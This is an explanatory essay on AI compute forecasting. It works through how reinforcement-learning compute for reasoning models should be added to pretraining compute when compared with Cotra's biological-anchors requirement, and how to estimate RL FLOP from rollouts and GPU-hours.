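# Counting reinforcement-learning compute in AI training-compute requirements

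## Training compute, reinforcement learning and the forecast they feed

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Forecasters use it to estimate when AI might change the world economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. They estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI system capable of this, and then the year a developer could afford it. Until recently, nearly all training compute went into one stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have used a growing share of it for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program grades the attempts. The two stages differ greatly in how much a model learns per operation, so it is no longer obvious how to add their compute together.

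### Operations, tokens and pretraining

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A FLOP count is a total, while speed is measured in FLOP per second. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the forecast described below. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, according to an analysis of how far reasoning training can grow by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. At full speed, one H100 would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to train GPT-3. Large training runs reach only 30 to 40 percent of full speed, so eight to ten years is more realistic, and developers use thousands of chips at once.

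A language model reads and produces text one token at a time, where a token is about a short word. In pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more likely, so it corrects the model at every token. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text fluently and has picked up a great deal of knowledge.

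Everything after that is called post-training. Some of it shapes how a model responds to users, such as how it refuses a malicious request. The relevant part here is reinforcement learning for reasoning and for agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools. It relies on a verifiable reward, a score that a program can compute, for example by checking whether an answer is right or whether code passes its tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the simplest form of the method, in which a response earns a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise.

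### One problem, sixteen attempts

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published an unusually full account of such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One problem in the paper is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The obvious approach is to square both sides twice, which gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0. This equation has four real roots, but squaring introduces false solutions. Only one root, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, solves the original equation, so it is the correct answer. A solver who forgets to discard the false roots and adds all four gets 0.

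In DeepSeek's procedure, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the rollouts differ. In one, it may square twice and stop, while in another it may identify the false roots and go back. DeepSeek allowed rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens for most of the run and up to 65,536 after that.

A program compares each rollout's final answer with the one on file and gives a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out.) Suppose four of the sixteen rollouts are correct. The pass rate on this problem is then 4 in 16, or 25 percent. This is an estimate of the success probability, which *F-GRPO* (2026) defines as the chance that a fresh rollout from the current model is correct.

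DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then uses the scores to update the model. It subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In this example the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the four correct rollouts more likely and those of the twelve wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the change small, the algorithm limits how much one update can gain by shifting a rollout's probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek used 32 problems per step, for a total of 512 rollouts.

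*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) states that every token in a response receives the same reward. A long detour that the model later abandons is therefore rewarded as much as the line of algebra that solved the problem, and the sound opening of a failed attempt is penalized as much as the mistake that ruined it. If all sixteen rollouts succeed, or all sixteen fail, each score equals the average and the comparison contributes nothing to the update, even though generating sixteen long answers used compute. RL compute, the FLOP that a developer uses for this stage, includes both generating the rollouts and updating the model.

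The method brought large gains, even if it is crude. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, a United States school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number. AIME is a common benchmark for reasoning models, as is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The research organisation METR uses a measure closer to practical work, called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

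### A requirement, a supply and a date

The best-known forecast based on training compute is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said this would mean growth ten times faster, with the world economy doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, instead has in mind AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

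Defining a system by its effect doesn't specify what the system looks like, and nobody can count the FLOP of an unspecified system. Cotra therefore forecast something narrower, a "transformative model". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes this as a single trained model that would have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution once many copies were running.

One half is the compute requirement, the number of FLOP it would take to train such a model. Nobody has trained one, so Cotra based her estimate on biology, mainly on estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, and assumed the algorithms of 2020. The hypotheses she gave most weight have medians from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how much experience the model must process for each useful data point. She told Filan that her whole distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

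The other half is supply, or how many FLOP a developer can afford in a given year. That depends on how much the developer will spend on one training run and how many FLOP a dollar buys. Cotra assumed that spending would keep growing until a single run cost 1 percent of the GDP of the largest country, and that the price of computation would keep falling for some time before levelling off.

Better algorithms complicate the comparison, because a FLOP in 2026 achieves more than a FLOP did in 2020. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical training FLOP multiplied by a factor for algorithmic improvement since a base year. In the framework that Open Philanthropy published after Cotra's, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes the same idea as the amount of compute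 that would have given the same performance without the new algorithms. It also notes that a single number simplifies the picture, since some improvements help more at larger scale and some help far more in mathematics than elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning makes algorithmic progress harder to estimate. The commonly used estimate, about threefold a year, comes from measuring how well models predict text, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it any better at predicting text. Partly for this reason, Redwood Research's best guess was that progress on the tasks people care about was nearer 4.5-fold a year. A forecaster could therefore count the gains from reinforcement learning as extra compute, as better algorithms, or accidentally as both.

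The forecast date is when the effective compute that a developer can afford reaches the requirement. If the requirement is R, today's supply is S, and supply grows by a factor of g each year, this takes log(R/S) / log(g) years. If R is ten thousand times S, the wait is 7.2 years when supply grows 3.6-fold a year and 3.9 years when it grows 10.7-fold. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of R, even a large error in the count moves the date by a modest amount. Doubling R in this example adds about six and a half months at the slower rate and three and a half at the faster one.

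Those two growth rates come from Astral Codex Ten, which gives 3.6-fold as the annual growth in effective compute that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected, and 10.7-fold as the growth in Epoch AI's data. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year rather than the forecast 30 percent. Cotra's median date was around 2050. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with the newer figures, he got 2030.

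Cotra used the date when someone could afford the training run as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive. It could arrive earlier if many specialised systems together did the job before one large model could, or later if developers had the compute but lacked suitable data and training environments. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE use her method for setting the compute requirement and add the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Anything unclear about the requirement in her report is therefore also unclear in these later models.

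### How the count became a question

All of this treats a training run as one number, which was harmless for years. When legislators drafted the European Union's AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. If pretraining is 95 percent of the total, leaving out the rest or counting it twice changes the total by about 5 percent, which is negligible beside 22 orders of magnitude.

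Reasoning models ended that arrangement. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute used in their reinforcement-learning stage was still small but was growing tenfold every few months, while total training compute grew about fourfold a year. At that pace, reinforcement-learning compute would catch up with the total within about a year, and its growth would then have to slow. The usual practice is still to add pretraining and reinforcement-learning compute without weights. Epoch AI does this in its own estimates, though it argues in the same article that a FLOP of reasoning training has lately brought far more capability than a further FLOP of pretraining.

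A hypothetical developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 50 for reinforcement learning. A forecaster wants one total to compare with a compute requirement.

The right total would be 100 if reinforcement learning only drew out abilities the model already had from pretraining, because the extra 50 units would then add nothing of the kind the requirement measures.

The total could be 150 if one FLOP of RL compute counts the same as one FLOP of pretraining. This makes sense if the total is meant to record how much arithmetic the developer performed and paid for.

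A forecaster who weights compute by the information it provides would get a total just over 100, say 101, because reinforcement learning gives the model a single score for a rollout of thousands of tokens, while pretraining corrects it at every token.

The total could also be far over 150, if the 50 units of RL compute improved the model as much as several hundred more units of pretraining would have. This depends on the exchange rate, which is the number of pretraining FLOP that would bring the same gain as one more FLOP of RL compute. At a constant rate of ten, the developer's total is 600.

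## Check what the compute requirement already includes

The right total for this developer depends on the requirement the forecaster compares it with. Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback far less often than pretraining does. A forecaster can account for this by raising the requirement or by discounting the RL compute, but shouldn't do both. Cotra raised the requirement, using a term she called the effective horizon length.

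### The formula

Cotra's estimate for most of her hypotheses is a product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is how much the model computes per subjective second. Epoch AI describes a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. For text, that is three or four words, regardless of how fast the chips process them. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one useful data point. K·P^α is the number of these data points that a model with P parameters needs.

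Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, to allow for the crudeness of 2020 architectures. She then derived P from F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she thought 0.1 to 10 such passes per second would match human speed. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters, and her central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain. She estimated the data requirement with a scaling law, an empirical rule for how the data a model needs grows with its size, setting K at about 1,700 and α at 0.8. Under this rule, a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the data, and one with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.

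Multiplying all the factors except H gives about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP per subjective second of horizon. H was her biggest source of uncertainty. She found every value from one second to several years plausible, and split the range into three cases.

| Case | Range of H | Median H | Cotra's median requirement (FLOP) | Product of the central values (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 2 × 10³² |
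| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 2 × 10³⁸ |

The figures in the last column come from simple multiplication and are 2 to 20 times higher than her medians, presumably because she combined whole probability distributions. Epoch AI reports the medians as 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷, so a factor of ten in any of these figures means little. It also reports that she gave the three cases weights of 15, 30 and 20 percent, and the rest to other anchors and the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

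The definition of H matters most for reinforcement learning. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes it in full: H is how much data the model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model improves or worsens its performance. Cotra listed several things that lengthen H, starting with sparsity of the true feedback signal. Others include noisy feedback, actions whose consequences take a long time to appear, and rare inputs that matter a great deal. She added that reinforcement learning problems tend to have longer horizons than text prediction.

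In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, so the horizon can be as short as a fraction of a second. In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, one score covers a rollout of up to 32,768 tokens. Cotra equates 300 billion tokens with about 3,000 years of human reading, or roughly three tokens per second, so a full-length rollout lasts nearly three subjective hours. If each rollout counts as one data point, a full-length rollout falls in the medium case.

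### A model that learns video games

Cotra gave a numerical example in which a developer wants a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. A person needs a few hours of play to get good at a new game, and she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and chose 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters.

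The number of data points is then 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying by 3,600 and by 10¹¹ gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 74 times the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3. She rounds the total to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the run would cost 200 million dollars, and she wasn't surprised that nobody had paid that much for a model that learns games.

The formula in her report has 10¹¹ where P should be. She seems to have written the figure for FLOP per second instead of the parameter count by mistake. With 10¹¹, the formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of nearly four billion dollars. Her stated answer requires a P of 3 × 10⁹.

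With a horizon of one second instead of one hour, the same model would need 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost about $65,000. The cost is proportional to H, so a problem with feedback once an hour costs 3,600 times as much as one with feedback every second.

### Why the horizon might be long, and what could shorten it

Cotra expected short-horizon training to be enough for most useful work, including customer service, routine coding and much factory work. Her case for long horizons was that a single transformative model would have to master new jobs or fields of research that its training data didn't cover, and learn them about as efficiently as a person does.

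Ordinary training is far less efficient than that. Professional StarCraft and Dota players train for a few years, while DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play and OpenAI's Dota program on 7,000. She doubted that researchers could design by hand a learning algorithm that would close this gap, since the standard one had not improved dramatically in decades. She thought they would more likely have to train a model to learn well (meta-learning).

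People's ability to learn evolved through natural selection, which took something like a generation to favor one animal over another for learning better. Over the relevant period, a generation lasted months or years, so Cotra took months to years as the naive default for H. One could train such a model by letting many copies compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes that last several subjective years, or by letting a model work for subjective years on a theorem or a novel and then grading the result.

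She also gave reasons why H might be much shorter:

- People can reward behaviour now that they expect to pay off later, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. A model can also imitate experts.
- A developer can train short reasoning steps, chain many of them together to reach a decision, and then train the model to produce that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in this way.
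- Skills from short problems may carry over to long ones. A model that has really learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length.
- Some valuable work comes in short episodes, such as a venture capitalist's decision about one company.
- The agent may only have to act at the start of an episode, after which the much cheaper simulated environment runs on alone until the result is clear.
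- The long-horizon part of a problem may be so simple that the model needs few examples of it.

OpenAI's Dota program, for example, played well with a horizon of only about two minutes, even though a game takes about 20, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra thought that techniques like these would need years of engineering, and that horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

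### Problems with a mixture of horizons

The last reason on that list comes with a formula. Cotra imagines a simulated creature with a complicated body. Learning to move at all is hard, but the feedback comes at once. Learning to keep going left is trivial, but the reward comes only after 10,000 steps. If the creature needs N data points for the first skill and M for the second, the average horizon is something like

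H = (N × 1 + M × 10⁴) / (N + M)

The average can stay close to 1 when N is much larger than M. She presents this as a toy example and doesn't know how well it represents real training.

The same formula describes a language model that goes through pretraining and then reinforcement learning. N is the number of pretraining data points, each with a horizon of 1, and M is the number of rollouts, each with a horizon of 10⁴. The algebra that follows is not in Cotra's report, but it takes only one step. The total number of data points, K·P^α, is N + M. Putting this and the average horizon into her main formula gives

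Training FLOP = F × (N + M × 10⁴)/(N + M) × (N + M) = F × N + F × M × 10⁴

The factor N + M cancels, leaving the compute for the pretraining data plus the compute for the rollouts, with each FLOP counted once. Cotra's formula for a mixture of horizons is therefore the same as counting at par.

The developer's division of compute also determines the average horizon, H. If reinforcement learning takes a share s of the total, then H = 1/(1 − s + s/10⁴), which is very close to 1/(1 − s) unless s is nearly 1.

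| RL share of total compute | Rollouts per 10,000 pretraining data points | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 33% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 99 | 99 |

The developer with 100 units of pretraining compute and 50 of reinforcement-learning compute has an average horizon of 1.5 and total compute of 150 units. With equal compute for each, the average horizon is 2. Each rollout then has a horizon 10,000 times that of a pretraining data point, but there is only one rollout for every 10,000 pretraining data points.

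These averages are small compared with the range Cotra considered. The bottom of her short case is a horizon of one subjective second. If a pretraining data point has that horizon, a developer would have to use about 31 times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining to reach the short case's median of 32 seconds. To go beyond the short case, reinforcement learning would have to use about a thousand times the pretraining compute.

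### Counting sparse feedback twice

In Cotra's formula, a rollout of 10,000 steps with one score at the end takes 10,000 times as much compute as a data point with immediate feedback. The requirement therefore already accounts for sparse feedback, and a forecaster who also discounts RL compute because a rollout delivers so few bits of information counts that sparsity twice.

Suppose the requirement is 200 units, made up of 100 units of pretraining and 100 of reinforcement learning (RL), and a developer does exactly this training. Counting RL compute one for one gives a total of 200, so the developer has met the requirement. A forecaster who reasons that a model learns no more from each rollout than from a single pretraining data point might divide the RL compute by 10,000. The total is then 100.01, and the developer seems to have done only half the required training. Reaching 200 on this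 count would take a million units of RL compute, although the requirement includes only 100.

A discount can still make sense with a different requirement. If a forecaster has estimated how much pretraining alone would produce a transformative model, the requirement doesn't account for long-horizon data or sparse feedback. RL compute then has to be converted into equivalent pretraining compute, at a rate that could be below or above one. Forecasts that adopted Cotra's way of setting the requirement also adopted its horizon term, so anyone using one needs to know which value of H it assumes before adjusting RL compute.

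The algebra shows how Cotra's formula counts RL compute, but it doesn't show how much capability a developer gets from that compute. It also assumes that the developer supplies the kind of data the requirement calls for. If a transformative model needs practice on projects that last a year, rollouts of three subjective hours may never provide it, however many FLOP the developer uses.

Cotra described three views of the right mixture of training data. On the first, text prediction gives the model nearly all the concepts it needs, so it takes very little further training to reach human level on long tasks. On the second, some fixed share of the data, perhaps 1 or 10 percent, has to be long-horizon practice. Each of those data points takes so much compute that together they account for almost all of the total. If just 1 percent of the data has a horizon of one year, the average horizon is more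 than three days.

On the third view, a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Cotra started out closest to the second view and ended up very uncertain. She noted that differing intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement over dates among the people she talked to.

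Cotra's genome anchor gives one way to limit the number of long-horizon examples a model needs. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so perhaps evolution's contribution to learning can be described in no more than that, and a model needs correspondingly few examples. The anchor's median is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, far below the long case. Cotra was sceptical, partly because of the video-game model. If the compute needed to train it depended on the size of a mouse's genome, someone could have trained it for two or three million dollars, but nobody had, despite various attempts at meta-learning.

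### How well the horizon term holds up

All of this assumes that a longer horizon multiplies the data a model needs. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested this most directly in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained small networks of different sizes on three kinds of problem: simple video games from the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. Scores in games don't rise smoothly with training, so they rated each model by the least compute any model in its family needed to reach the same score. By this measure, performance followed a power law in model size and amount of practice, much as it does in text prediction.

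Two of Hilton and colleagues' results support the shape of Cotra's formula. First, the best model size grew as compute raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the problem. Cotra's α of 0.8 corresponds to a power of 0.56, which is inside that range, though Hilton and colleagues warn against taking their exact values literally. Second, some problems needed far more training than others at the same model size, and H in Cotra's formula is a multiplier for this kind of difference. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits. In generative modelling, by comparison, images needed about 20 times as much as language.

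The horizon had a weaker effect than the formula implies. In the digit task, the network got a reward after every label, but the researchers made the training algorithm spread credit for each reward over a stretch of 1 to 256 earlier labels (the horizon). A longer horizon made it harder to tell which action had earned the reward. The practice needed to reach 99 percent accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. If the fixed part were 100 times as large as the part for a single step, a horizon of 100 would only about double the practice needed with a horizon of 1. A forecaster who sets H equal to the length of a rollout could therefore overestimate the requirement.

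But the toy task lacks sparse rewards, the feature that matters most for reasoning models. The networks got a reward at every step, whereas a reasoning model gets one only after thousands of tokens. Each digit was also independent of the one before, so the networks never had to explore to find a good sequence of actions. Sparse rewards could raise the requirement again, but we can't tell by how much from this experiment. The networks also started from scratch, and a pretrained model should need less practice.

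Newer evidence suggests that the penalty can be worse than proportional. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Even with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data, many existing algorithms levelled off far below the best possible performance. The researchers suspect that the long horizon is the main cause. If so, no multiplier on the data would be large enough for those algorithms, and only shortening the horizon would help. Reasoning models learn from fresh attempts and start from a pretrained model, so it isn't clear how far this applies to them.

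Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* argues against using H for numerical forecasts. The feedback loop for running a company can be up to eight orders of magnitude longer than the one for balancing a pole, but nobody would train a model to run a company by waiting years for each data point. A developer would do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones, so applying the formula with the company's own horizon greatly overestimates the requirement. Measuring the multiplier by experiment is also difficult, and even leading laboratories have published scaling exponents that were probably wrong. In a discussion below the post, its author leans towards shorter horizons because researchers have often turned long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones.

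The post also proposes a fix, which is to divide training into phases, give each its own horizon, and estimate the compute for each separately. Pretraining would have a horizon of 1, and reinforcement learning from human feedback would have a longer one. Epoch had not tested this. Adding up the phases gives the same sum as Cotra's formula for mixtures, so the proposal also amounts to counting at par, but it lets a forecaster see what each phase contributes.

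An early argument for short horizons was that the long-horizon phase would use negligible compute. A developer would pretrain on text and then fine-tune briefly on the long task, so the average horizon would stay near 1. This is Cotra's first view of the mixture, and it was a fair description of language models while pretraining made up 90 percent or more of total compute. RL compute has since grown enough to make the premise doubtful, but the conclusion still holds, because even equal budgets for the two phases only raise the average horizon to 2.

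### Horizon length in hindsight

Since 2025, "horizon" has usually meant METR's time horizon, a measure of what a finished model can do. Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses it this way in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The effective horizon length in her 2020 report is about the experience a model needs during training. AI Futures Project also notes that its definition differs from hers.

Scott Alexander conflates the two in his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten. He describes Cotra's cases as planning horizons of seconds, weeks or years, and argues that METR's results have ruled out the first, since models already complete most tasks that take people seconds and are approaching tasks that take a full day. He thinks years are unlikely too, because people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year. He concludes that all three cases were off by at least a factor of ten,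 based on the AI Futures team's guess that serious self-improvement would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months.

METR's results don't rule out the short case and may favour it. AI Futures Project guesses that AI training is perhaps 90 percent next-token prediction and 9 percent simple coding problems and short essays. If models with such training can complete tasks that take people hours, short-horizon learning carries over to long tasks, as Cotra thought it might. Better evidence against the short case would be a model trained with well over 10³² FLOP of effective compute, on her 2020 scale, that still wasn't transformative. The argument about dividing up projects doesn't settle the long case either, because Cotra based that case on how long evolution needed to select for better learners and gave little weight to the length of human projects.

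Alexander also argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters. He writes that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He adds that differences between the horizon cases are small next to the twelve orders of magnitude AI has to cross and the effect of better algorithms. But the short and long medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is more than half of those twelve. The forecast barely changes because the anchors he removes lie on both sides of the one he keeps. This isn't evidence for the middle anchor, since bad estimates can cancel out too. A forecaster confident that the horizon is short, or that it is long, would get a very different requirement from Cotra's average. By comparison, leaving out RL compute altogether would only halve the total for a developer whose RL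 compute equals the rest of its training compute.

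## Measure the compute of a reinforcement-learning run

Developers rarely publish how much RL compute they used, so forecasters usually have to estimate it. They can work from the model's size and the number of tokens in its rollouts, or from the number of hours the chips ran. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-documented cases, the two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

### From tokens to FLOP

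A language model does about two operations per parameter to generate a token, a multiplication and an addition, so each generated token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. Training on that token takes about 6N more, with 2N used to run the model forward again to get its probabilities and 4N used to work backward to find how each parameter should change. A token that the model both generates and trains on therefore takes about 8N in total. A pretraining token takes about 6N, because the model doesn't have to generate the text.

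N must count only active parameters, those the model uses for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1, has 671 billion parameters. Most of them are in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these, so 37 billion parameters are active. Using all 671 billion would overstate the compute 18-fold.

Developers don't always train on everything the model generates. If u is the share of generated tokens that reach the update, then

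RL FLOP = rollouts × average tokens per rollout × N × (2 + 6u)

The compute per generated token is 8N if the developer trains on every rollout, 5N if it trains on half, and close to 2N if it trains on almost none.

The share depends largely on how hard the problems are. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) recommends a training recipe that drops any group whose 16 rollouts all succeed or all fail. The recipe drops about 1 percent of groups at a pass rate of 25 percent, and 85 percent of groups at a pass rate of 1 percent. A developer training only on problems with a 1 percent pass rate would use 2.9N of compute for each token the model generates, or about 19N for each token that reaches the update.

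The 8N rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Attention takes more operations per token as the rollout gets longer. According to Epoch AI's *what went into training deepseek r1*, attention in DeepSeek-V3 takes as many operations as the parameters do once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, this only happens at around 50,000. Ege Erdil's estimate therefore uses 4N for generating a token and 4N for the backward pass. He assumed that the developer needn't run the model forward a second time, so his total is also 8N.

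In practice, a run usually includes a second forward pass. Khatri and colleagues, for example, generate rollouts and train on separate chips with different software, so the training chips have to compute the probabilities again. DeepSeek penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, which requires another forward pass through that copy. With attention and these extra passes included, the compute for R1 would be closer to 12N per token, 50% more than the simple rule gives. Miscounting the rollouts can cause a much larger error.

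Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is a small example. The model has 14 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning lasted 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, for a total of 46,080 rollouts. Epoch AI took an average length of 10,000 tokens per rollout from the midpoint of a graph, which gives about 460 million tokens, and multiplied by 6N to get 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 6N multiplier covers only training. Including generation raises the figure to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, still less than 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining compute.

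### What belongs in the count

The formula covers the rollouts of the model being trained. Developers also run a lot of other computation alongside these rollouts, and published figures differ in how much of it they include.

RL compute should include discarded rollouts because generating them uses chip time too. GPU-hours already include them, but an estimate based on the size of the training batches omits them unless the forecaster adds 2N FLOP for each discarded token.

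Reward models are separate models that score answers a program can't check. DeepSeek trained two of them for R1, one on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked for helpfulness and one on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Building a reward model can involve generating millions of responses, which regulatory counts leave out, according to an article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained does the grading itself, so grading consists of more generated tokens, which a forecaster can count at 2N each.

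Synthetic data is text that another model writes for training. Generating it for phi-4, the base model of Phi-4-reasoning, took the equivalent of about 25 percent of the pretraining compute, a high share. The European Union's AI Act counts this compute, but Epoch AI leaves it out of its totals, which makes some reasoning models appear to have needed very little compute. Before reinforcement learning (RL), Phi-4-reasoning trained on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Both models therefore began RL with abilities that another developer had used RL compute to produce.

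Teacher models raise the same problem on a larger scale. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher assigns to each token. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Most official counts include only the student's training run.

A forecaster who looked only at the last stage of DeepSeek-V4's training would find no reinforcement learning from rewards, although the specialist models behind it had gone through a great deal. DeepSeek first trained more than ten of these specialists, each with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its own field. It then merged them by having the final model write its own rollouts and learn to match the relevant specialist's probabilities at every token. This merging stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for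 the previous version. If the final model and the specialist are the same size, merging takes about 10N FLOP per token: 2N for the final model to write the token, 2N for the specialist to read it and 6N for training.

Test environments are the simulated computers and websites in which a model practises agentic tasks. DeepSeek's system runs hundreds of thousands of them at once. They run mostly on ordinary processors, so a FLOP count for AI chips doesn't include them. But the AI chips may sit idle while a program grades the model's work, and DeepSeek found grading slow enough for R1 that it scheduled other work to overlap with it. Developers also use models to create environments, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 when it generated tools, tasks and grading rubrics. That compute doesn't fit neatly into the usual counts.

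Most published figures exclude failed runs and preliminary experiments. Epoch AI leaves them out of its R1 estimate, and DeepSeek's published hours for R1 don't include the trials it first ran on a 30-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues are unusual in reporting a total. Their whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and its largest run took 100,000. They set out to compare methods, so the ratio of total compute to the largest run could be quite different at a company training a product.

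Which of these to include depends on the requirement. Cotra's requirement is the compute for one model's training run, so the total should include discarded rollouts and running reward models, but not failed experiments. It's less clear whether to count the compute for a teacher model. The student wouldn't have its abilities without the teacher, but a developer that distils five students from one teacher trains the teacher only once. A forecaster who wants to know what a developer can afford should include all of these.

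### FLOP and GPU-hours

Many accounts of reinforcement learning report GPU-hours instead of FLOP. Chips usually perform far fewer FLOP per hour when generating rollouts than when training, so GPU-hours usually overstate the rollouts' share of FLOP.

The bottleneck is the speed of reading memory. An H200, a newer relative of the H100, can do about 200 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and each token needs only two operations per parameter, so the chip has to apply each parameter it reads to about 200 tokens at once to stay busy. That is easy in pretraining, where the chip processes whole documents together. In generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so a rollout supplies only one token at a time, and the chip would need to run about 200 rollouts in parallel. Splitting the model into experts raises that number. DeepSeek-V3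 sends each token through 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert processes only one token in 32.

Rollouts also differ in length, so if the developer waits for the slowest one before updating the model, most of the chips do little work near the end of each round. Khatri and colleagues tested a setup in which some chips keep generating while others update the model. It reached about the same performance as the more common method with much less chip time, because the chips were idle less.

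Even so, they used far less than their chips' full capacity. Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps. Assuming the largest batches and longest rollouts they mention, the 8N rule gives about 3 × 10²² FLOP. That is roughly a tenth of what H100s could have done in 100,000 GPU-hours, and they used GB200s, which are faster.

Suppose the hypothetical developer with 100 units of pretraining compute and 50 units of RL compute runs its GPUs at 40 percent of full speed in pretraining and 10 percent in RL. RL then accounts for a third of the developer's FLOP but two thirds of its GPU-hours. If the 100 and 50 units were GPU-hours instead of FLOP, RL would use only 12.5 percent as many FLOP as pretraining.

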